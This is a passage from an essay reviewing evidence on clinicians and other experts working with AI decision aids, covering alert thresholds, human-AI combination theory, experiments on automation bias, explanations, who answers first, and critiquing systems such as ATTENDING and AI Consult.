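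A clinician might dismiss a true alert even without fatigue. When only 14% of alerts are true, it is sensible to demand stronger evidence before treating, and some septic patients won't meet that standard. Woods made a related point when describing this model and a similar one by Robinson and Sorkin. A detector's output quickly loses value as evidence if the detector is biased towards or against raising the alarm, even when its sensitivity is high. Woods also cites Robinson and Sorkin's analysis for the warning that a human and machine together can do worse than the machine alone.

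A hospital should therefore choose the threshold using data on how its staff respond to alerts. The best setting may differ between a quiet ward and a crowded emergency department, even if they use the same software.

### No free lunch

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that no fixed rule for combining two opinions is safe in every situation. Such rules include averaging the opinions and following whoever is more confident.

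Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no questions. Each party states a probability, and each is *calibrated*, which means, for example, that 70% of the patients it gives a 70% chance of sepsis have sepsis. A rule takes the two probabilities and returns yes or no. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is always at least as accurate as the less accurate party, a far lower standard than complementarity. They showed that the only reliable rules always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain.

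Another invented example shows how a sensible rule can fail. A clinician and a program assess 200 patients with suspected sepsis.

| Clinician's estimate | Program's estimate | Patients | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 |

The clinician and the program are both calibrated. The clinician gives 100 patients a 90% chance of sepsis, and 90 of them have it. The clinician gives the other 100 a 40% chance, and 40 of them have it. The same is true of the program. If each answers yes whenever its estimate is above 50%, each is right about 150 of the 200 patients, or 75%.

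Suppose the hospital follows whichever party is more confident. Whenever they disagree, this rule follows the party that said 90% and is wrong all 20 times. It gets 140 patients right, or 70%, which is worse than either party alone. Averaging fails in the same way, because the average of 90% and 40% is 65%, which also counts as a yes. Each party's 90% estimates are accurate overall but badly wrong for the patients the other party puts at 40%.

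In the same example, someone who had kept a record of past disagreements would know that these patients don't have sepsis. Answering no for all 20 would bring the total to 160 correct answers, or 80%, and the pair would achieve complementarity. Peng and colleagues conclude that successful combinations depend either on independent judgements or on knowledge of how the parties' judgements relate to each other and to the outcomes. They see more promise in learning from joint records, because nobody can guarantee that a human and an algorithm judge independently. Some deferral systems, which decide when the AI should pass a case to a human, learn from such records.

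The exception for certainty is also useful because it allows one party to make all the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes, such as a blood result that belongs to a different patient. Strictly, 99% confidence is not enough, because the remaining 1% might be concentrated in the cases where the parties disagree.

The theorem shows that every such rule fails in some cases, but those cases may be rare. In practice, statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements frequently achieve complementarity (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*). The theorem also applies only when the human and the AI exchange nothing but probabilities. If the clinician can ask why the program is uncertain, or order a test that would settle the matter, the two have more information to work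 with.

### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The researchers compared tests with different scoring using Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

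When people outperformed the AI, the human-AI combination beat both by an average of 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. The sepsis-treatment experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues may fit the first pattern, since the physicians were better than the software, though their gain from its single recommendation was not statistically significant.

In more than 95% of the systems, the human saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the analysis mainly covers recommendation aids. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI. Their average result was positive, but with so few experiments, this could easily be due to chance.

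In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* covering only generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the system will add new studies as they appear.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Results that include the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
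| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better party | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two sets of studies hardly overlap, so their agreement is good evidence that the shortfall is real. Generative AI has not removed it. Fewer than one in ten of the newer results could have shown a human and AI together doing better than either alone, because the rest came from experiments that did not test the AI by itself.

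A 2024 analysis found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the person was stronger than the AI, but this finding now looks less certain. In an analysis of newer studies, the combination beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. The newer analysis did find better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This association is exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

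There are other reasons to be somewhat cautious about the 2026 figures. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They accepted only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so the results largely describe older models. Both analyses also used a slightly inflated baseline, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate how good the better party is. That could explain a little of the shortfall, but probably not most of it.

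A more serious objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger and colleagues reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical study had one session, no practice, about 30 cases and no feedback on whether an answer was correct. Only ten studies included conditions with feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the combination scored 0.31 below the better of the human or AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, it scored 0.30 above, although the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain.

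None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the result. But the result makes sense given what Peng and colleagues proved, since feedback shows people in which kinds of cases the AI tends to be right when they disagree. This is difficult to learn with sepsis, because a clinician who gives antibiotics to a patient who then recovers may never find out whether the patient had it. Hospitals could help by reviewing disagreements after the final diagnosis and showing staff the results.

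Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in health care when they pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it, which gives some support to shared control.

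Broader reviews can seem more optimistic. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies, most of which reported benefits for the team, but the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. A "benefit" in such a study may be only augmentation. For clinicians working with language models, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

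*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) calls this persistent shortfall the "synergy gap". It argues that designers have concentrated on explanations, trust and interfaces, which are only part of the problem. It maps six elements that designers should consider: the social and technical setting, assumptions about how people make decisions, the people involved, the AI's capabilities, the interaction, and how evaluators judge the whole. The paper grew out of workshops and has no new data, so it can't show which element matters most. Its more useful questions for designers include how much the human's information overlaps with the AI's and how much effort either would need to get more.

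### When the AI is the better diagnostician

The 2024 results suggest that complementarity is hardest to achieve when the AI is stronger than the human, and AI is now stronger on some diagnostic tasks. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, on the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two experienced physicians each proposed diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the proposals and could rarely tell which came from the AI.

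| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when there was the least information and the most urgency. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a study of 154 emergency patients at a Chinese hospital, the best model got the main diagnosis right in 90.0% of cases, compared with 77.5% for junior emergency doctors. Newer models are considerably stronger than any of the models in these studies.

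Brodeur and colleagues also compared their results with scores from earlier experiments in which physicians had used GPT-4, an older model. On six difficult diagnostic cases from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians with access to it scored 76%, barely above the 74% of physicians without it, so most of what the model could have contributed did not reach their final answers. On five cases about managing patients, GPT-4 alone did no better than physicians who had it (42% and 41%). A preview version of o1 scored 89% on those five cases.

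Some arithmetic shows when a human reviewer will lower accuracy. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $c$ the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and $w$ the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overturns. The person improves the result only if

$$(1 - a)\,c > a\,w$$

Suppose a clinician corrects 60% of a program's mistakes and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct answers. If the program is right in 800 cases out of 1,000, the clinician fixes 120 mistakes and introduces 40, and accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. If the program is right in 950 cases, the same clinician fixes 30 mistakes and introduces about 48, and accuracy falls from 95% to about 93%. This clinician improves accuracy only when the program is right less than about 92% of the time. For a real clinician the threshold would probably be lower, because a better program's remaining mistakes are likely to be harder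 to spot.

A human check may not always make a system safer, though people commonly assume it does. A hospital can test this by counting how often clinicians are right and how often they are wrong when they override the software. If they are wrong more often than right, the hospital should narrow the grounds for overriding or help clinicians learn when the software fails.

Critics say such comparisons are unfair to doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that text-only tests deprive physicians of much of what they normally use. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that emergency decisions are often more about where a patient should go and what to do immediately than about naming the disease. But their emergency experiment is less open to the criticism that researchers use tidy, artificial cases, because it used real, unstructured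 records. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public, in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

Those records exist because nurses and doctors examined the patients and wrote down what they found. The model's score without a clinician therefore already reflects a good deal of human work, and gathering evidence remains part of the clinician's role. But this is a weaker argument for giving the clinician the final decision on the diagnosis, because once a nurse notes that a patient looks grey and clammy, the software can use that observation too. The clinician keeps an advantage when an impression is hard to put into words or there is no time to record it.

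A clinician might also contribute at the stages where software is weakest. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases. The models were worse at differential diagnosis, or listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, than at making the final diagnosis or managing the patient. This doesn't establish that a doctor would produce a better list, and in the Boston records the model's lead over physicians was widest at triage, where the list matters most.

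Accuracy can also be the wrong goal, because it counts a missed case of sepsis and an unnecessary dose of antibiotics as equal mistakes. Suppose a clinician can add patients to the software's treatment list but cannot remove any, and adds 20, four of whom have sepsis. Accuracy falls because 16 of the additions are wrong, but four patients get treatment they would have missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the unnecessary treatment harms the other 16.

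A better diagnostic model does not settle which treatment to choose, because that depends partly on values. Two patients with the same diagnosis may reasonably choose different treatments. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should set the goals and approve decisions with serious consequences, because an AI system cannot bear responsibility for harm. This is a good reason for people to decide what the system is for and which risks are acceptable. It doesn't follow that they should reconsider every diagnosis, and clinicians who do this with a program more accurate than they are may be answerable for errors the program alone would not have made.

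Decision software may be unavailable, or a case may be unlike those it was trained on. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that a decision aid should leave clinicians enough of the reasoning that they stay able to work without it. On that view, a hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy on ordinary days so that staff can still diagnose sepsis during an outage. How much accuracy to give up depends on how often outages and unfamiliar cases occur, and on whether training away from live patients could preserve the same skills with less loss of accuracy.

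## What happens when the AI proposes an answer

People working with AI advice often do worse than the person or the AI would alone, whichever is better. One reason may be that seeing the AI's answer changes how people reason about a case well before they decide whether to accept it.

When a clinician sees a feverish, confused patient and no alert has appeared, the clinician has to think of possible causes. Each one suggests something to look for, such as a stiff neck (meningitis) or a new medicine that can cause confusion. If the screen already reads "possible sepsis", the task becomes checking for sepsis. The clinician looks at the blood pressure and may never ask about the medicine. If the check is inconclusive, sepsis remains the working diagnosis because nobody has developed another. The alert has affected which causes the clinician thought of, which data they examined, and which diagnosis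 stood by default.

### Thirty pilots and a storm forecast

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports all three effects in an experiment with 30 pilots from eight major airlines. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each rerouted four simulated flights around bad weather while thinking aloud, so the researchers could follow their reasoning.

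The planning software displayed routes on a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and calculated the fuel and time each route would need. The researchers made three versions and gave each to ten pilots. In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes by clicking on one navigation point after another. The constraints version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also opened each case with a suggested route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

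In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Nine of the ten pilots in the constraints group and nine in the automatic group took the computer's route. Only two of the sketchers chose that route, and six flew a wider path around the storm. The sketchers had to plan one leg at a time, and at one navigation point they had to choose between turning towards the destination and staying north for longer. They zoomed in to decide, which showed them how close the earlier turn came to the storm. Several then considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

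Most pilots in the other two groups looked at the computer's route on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. All ten sketchers displayed the network of airways, from which they could build another route, but only half of the automatic group did. This did no harm in Case 1, because every route the pilots considered was reasonable.

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered storms, some too tall to fly over. The software treated the forecast as certain, which was a serious weakness. Under its default limits of no turbulence and no rain, it recommended an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms that might grow and merge. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, it recommended a safer route to the west. One sketcher, three pilots in the constraints group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route.

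Blind trust doesn't explain this result. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out detailed routes in more than one general direction.

| | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions explored alternatives, more than in either of the other groups. One of them sketched a western route but rejected it because the forecast included moderate turbulence over the last third of the flight, so he took the computer's suggestion. In the debriefing he said he would prefer the western route. Several others in his group also rejected their own alternative for a single fault and never asked whether the computer's route would still be safe if the storms moved. Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance"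 too shallow a label to help a designer, since it doesn't identify the step at which the reasoning went wrong.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The comparison is four pilots against one, which is weak evidence. If five of those 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route with either version, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time. The differences in Case 1 are much less likely to be due to chance, but nobody there chose a bad route. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a suggestion changes reasoning than of how often it leads to a dangerous decision. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) drew on results from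 27 flight dispatchers as well as 30 pilots, and concluded that an early recommendation influences both how people assess the situation and which solution they choose.

Working without a suggestion had drawbacks too. In Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, the storm looked smaller to the south, but a southern route ran into headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three sketchers had never opened the wind display. All ten pilots in the automatic group went north. In Case 3, one sketcher went east around the storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. The sketcher who chose the dangerous gap in that case did so by repeatedly picking the next point that looked clearest and never comparing whole routes.

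Layton and colleagues concluded that "avoid excessive automation" is too simple a rule. They suggested that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to examine the weather to choose. They also thought pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one. A computer could also warn about a route that passed close to a developing storm, but its designers would first have to realise that the forecast might be wrong.

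### Physicians with language models

A language model can propose a diagnosis for almost any case, and its mistakes are less predictable than the flight planner's. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians got a small gain from GPT-4. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* gives a plausible range for the effect, from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8. A related trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 physicians on what to do for a patient, such as whether to biopsy a lung nodule at once or wait. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case.

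More recent trials have found larger gains. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to work with or without a language model. Students with the model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. One patient had granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. None of the students without the model chose that diagnosis, but 85.3% of those with the model did. A proposed answer can therefore add to the options a person considers as well as narrow them, especially when the person has little experience of the disease.

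Specialists also benefit from AI suggestions. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then reconsidered them after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Some of that gain may come from looking at the cases twice, since no comparison group reconsidered them without the suggestions.

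In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Participants in the AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. Their final list of up to three diagnoses included the right one 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

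Participants often rejected the AI's correct answers. In 178 responses, the participant was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, but the participant switched to a correct answer in only 85 of them. Bentegeac and colleagues call this a failure of uptake. They found much less evidence of the opposite problem, since only one of 69 initially correct responses became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appear to include every initially correct response in the AI group, even those where GPT-5 was also correct, so the risk when a physician is right and the AI is wrong could be well above one in 69.

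Before seeing any suggestion, the AI group was right only 25.4% of the time, well below the 37.2% of the group that never expected one. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so the AI group may have put less effort into a first answer they knew they could revise. If so, asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's does not guarantee that they will think as hard as they would alone.

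### When the advice is wrong

Some researchers measure the effect of bad advice by planting errors in it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

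| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the advice was wrong.

Even physicians trained in AI can be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's reasoning scores were 14 points lower than the other group's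 after statistical adjustment, and it named the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice. Some of the drop therefore comes from losing useful help, and neither experiment shows that participants would have done better without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

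People also make some of the same mistakes as the AI when they haven't seen its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested software that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses during it. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. After statistical adjustment, they had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the display and 62.3% without it. The software kept running in the background when the display was off, so the researchers could compare its wrong suggestions with the diagnoses physicians reached on their own.

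When the software was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations with the display and 38.8% without it. The 55.8% alone overstates the software's effect, because physicians would have made many of these mistakes anyway, probably because the same cases are hard for both. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. The research team also has a link to Medsys AI, which makes the software, so an independent replication would be valuable.

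One way to limit the harm from wrong AI advice is to tell people when to doubt it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), researchers gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to catch than errors ChatGPT makes on its own. The light would show green for a wrong answer if the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

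There is less evidence from real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' cases before they see a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes written by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes written by physicians who did not, and it did little better than chance. They took this as compelling evidence that physicians were not copying the AI's assessments, which seems too strong. If the chatbot usually reached the conclusion the physician would have reached, the two sets of notes would look similar even if physicians were copying. Comparing all the notes could also miss copying in the few cases where the AI was wrong, which are the cases that matter for this question.

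### Who should go first

An obvious safeguard is to have the clinician decide before seeing the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate* with 70 US physicians. They used the same cases as Goh and colleagues and a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to collaborate. Physicians in one group could use the AI from the start. Those in the other first answered with conventional resources, such as medical reference sites, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. It replied with its own assessment and a summary of where the two assessments agreed and differed.

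Physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its assessment first and 82% when it gave its assessment second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups scored higher than the 75% that physicians in the AI-second group had scored before consulting the AI, but lower than the AI alone, which scored about 90%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that mattered most for action, the AI-first group scored about nine points higher than the AI-second group. After physicians in the AI-second group saw the AI's assessment, their scores on those parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

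These results favour letting a strong AI go first, at least on written cases that it usually gets right. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite earlier research that also supports this. In that research, suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect when they saw them afterwards. But early advice also has more influence when it is wrong. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists and found that they anchored on advice they saw at the start. The AI was better than the radiologists, but its help produced only marginal gains because they also relied on its mistakes.

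The best order therefore depends on how often the AI is right when the person would be wrong. A hospital benefits from showing the AI's suggestion first if the software is much better than its staff on the cases they see. If the software often fails on complicated patients, it is better for clinicians to form their own opinion first, even though they will then reject some good advice, as the kidney specialists did.

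When the physician answers first, the AI can also become less independent. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases in which the AI had seen the physician's answer with 29 in which it had not, and found that the AI tended to repeat the physician's ideas. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the cases where it had seen them, compared with 3% where it had not. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's views, but it evidently did not keep the two separate.

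A physician who gets such a reply may take it as independent confirmation when it partly repeats the physician's own view. The repetition isn't always harmful, since the physician may be right, but it makes the physician and the AI more likely to share the same mistakes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports tests of eight models on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which a clinician's reasoning sometimes improved the AI's advice and sometimes made it worse. A developer could keep the physician's view from influencing the model's answer by having the model analyse the case in a separate session and record its answer before it receives the physician's.

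### Why explanations often fail to help

Explanations, the usual remedy for bad AI advice, are meant to help users spot faulty reasoning but may not reduce the harm. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models and found that adding explanations did not significantly reduce the harm those predictions caused. Explanations may add little even when the AI is mostly right. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant.

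Spitzer and colleagues reported a more encouraging result for written explanations. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gains from the other two formats were small enough that they could be due to chance.

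The researchers concluded that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes, but their figures only partly support this. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. Where the AI listed five diagnoses, the table counts only matches with its top choice.

| What the radiologist saw | AI right, sound explanation | AI right, faulty explanation | AI wrong, sound explanation | AI wrong, faulty explanation |
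|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when it gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave almost no explanation. They also accepted its correct diagnoses at least as readily when its reasoning was faulty as when it was sound, which suggests that many weren't using the reasoning to check the answer. Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning probably came from GPT-4's higher accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer. One analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning, but another, limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format,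 found no significant advantage.

The ranked list did worst at protecting radiologists from mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so people stop searching for others. Designers may therefore not be able to keep users thinking by showing them several options, as Layton and colleagues had hoped to do with pilots. The comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-4 made its mistakes on partly different cases in each format.

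An explanation can be true and still leave out the reason the answer is wrong. The flight planner could have correctly explained that its eastern route was the shortest one free of forecast turbulence and rain. The mistake was treating the forecast as certain, and the explanation would have omitted this because the program did not account for the possibility that a forecast could be wrong. Sepsis software might likewise accurately list a fast pulse, a fever and a high white cell count, but not mention a drug that could have caused them because the drug is missing from the record.

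Greengrass contrasts an AI-generated explanation with a simple clinical score, whose rules a doctor can inspect directly. The explanation is another output that somebody has to check, and its fluency is not evidence that it is right.

Checking an AI's answer takes knowledge and time. A clinician who knows enough to find the flaw in a diagnosis may be close to being able to make the diagnosis unaided, while one who doesn't may find a wrong explanation as convincing as a right one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. An explanation is therefore most useful when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem, for instance by pointing to a laboratory result or a shadow on a scan that the clinician can examine. It could also list information the software did not have, such as a drug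 missing from its data, which would prompt the clinician to ask about it.

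## AI that criticises or supports human reasoning

A decision aid can also comment on an answer that the person has produced. With a critiquing aid, a clinician proposes a diagnosis or plan and the software checks it for errors, omissions and risks. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, presented such programs as a complement to conventional expert systems, because they support the user's own decision instead of suggesting one independently. Similarly, a spelling checker underlines a doubtful word but leaves the wording to the writer.

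Critiquing is one of several kinds of aid that help people decide without giving them an answer. Some set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, or help with an earlier step such as choosing a test. Designers can also deliberately slow people down so that they think before accepting a machine's answer.

These designs try to avoid the problem the pilots had with their flight planner, whose suggested route shaped what they examined. But asking people to answer first is probably not enough. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first scored no better than those who used the AI from the start. If critiquing helps, it must be because the comments make errors easier to find and fix.

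### How a critiquing aid works

Perry Miller described one of the first critiquing aids, ATTENDING, in 1983. An anaesthetist entered a patient's medical problems and an anaesthetic plan, and the program wrote a critique of the plan. In *Critiquing systems for decision support* (2006), a survey for Canada's defence research agency, Irandoust credits Miller with the term "critic" for this kind of software.

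A clinician treating a patient with possible sepsis might order an antibiotic and two litres of fluid. A critiquing aid must first infer the plan's goals, here to treat an infection and raise the blood pressure. ATTENDING did this by breaking an anaesthetist's plan into goals and subgoals, then evaluating each in turn. Next, the software compares the plan with its rules or with a model of good practice. It might find that two litres of fluid is risky because the patient has heart failure. It then determines whether the problem is serious enough to mention, and whether to interrupt or wait until the clinician has finished. Finally, it displays a comment, which may point out the risk, suggest a smaller dose or prompt the clinician to reconsider.

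Irandoust distinguishes two ways of making the comparison. A comparative critic, such as ATTENDING, works out its own plan and reports where the clinician's differs. This works well when there are only a few good plans, but when several very different plans would do, the software may flag a sound one because it differs from its own. It may also push users towards its own plan, much as a recommendation aid would.

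An analytical critic checks a plan for particular faults without solving the problem. JANUS, a program for designing kitchens, flagged poor arrangements of units but could not design a good kitchen or find every fault in a bad one. Engineers can build such a critic with incomplete knowledge, which makes it useful where nobody could write down all the rules an expert system would need. However, if the critic makes no comment, the plan may still contain a fault that nobody wrote a rule for.

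Irandoust cites Rhein-Desel and Puppe, who doubted that critiquing would work for medical diagnosis, where the knowledge needed to criticise a decision is itself complicated. Large language models have weakened this objection, because a developer can now describe a type of error in ordinary language, add a few examples, and have the model check almost any patient's notes for it.

Software also needs access to the plan while the person is forming it. *Embedding Critics in Design Environments* argues that critics are most effective when developers build them into the programs people already work in. A clinician who has to copy a plan into a separate tool will often not bother.

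### The blood-bank experiment

Before a transfusion, a medical technologist may have to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack a donor's red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with cells of known types and uses the pattern of reactions to rule antibodies in or out. A mistake can lead to a dangerous transfusion.

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a program that critiques how people identify antibodies. Two groups of medical technologists solved the same four cases, one with the program's critiques and the other with no decision support. The group with critiques had a much lower misdiagnosis rate, and a difference that large would arise by chance fewer than five times in a million.

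In one of the four cases, the computer's knowledge was inadequate. Technologists with the program still tended to do better than those without it, although the difference could be due to chance. This is encouraging because people working with brittle software often do worse when its knowledge is inadequate. Guerlain and colleagues attributed the result to the technologists doing the task themselves, which gave them a basis for judging each comment in the context of their own work. A faulty comment about one step also leaves the rest of the person's reasoning in place, unlike a faulty recommendation, which can replace all of it.

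The experiment is good evidence that critiquing can help, but it did not compare critiques with recommendations. The task also suits critiquing unusually well, because a technologist rules out antibodies one at a time on the screen, where software can check each step. A doctor working out why a patient is confused may write down very little until the end, so software would have little to check before then.

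### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2025 Penda introduced a critiquing aid called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or medications, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

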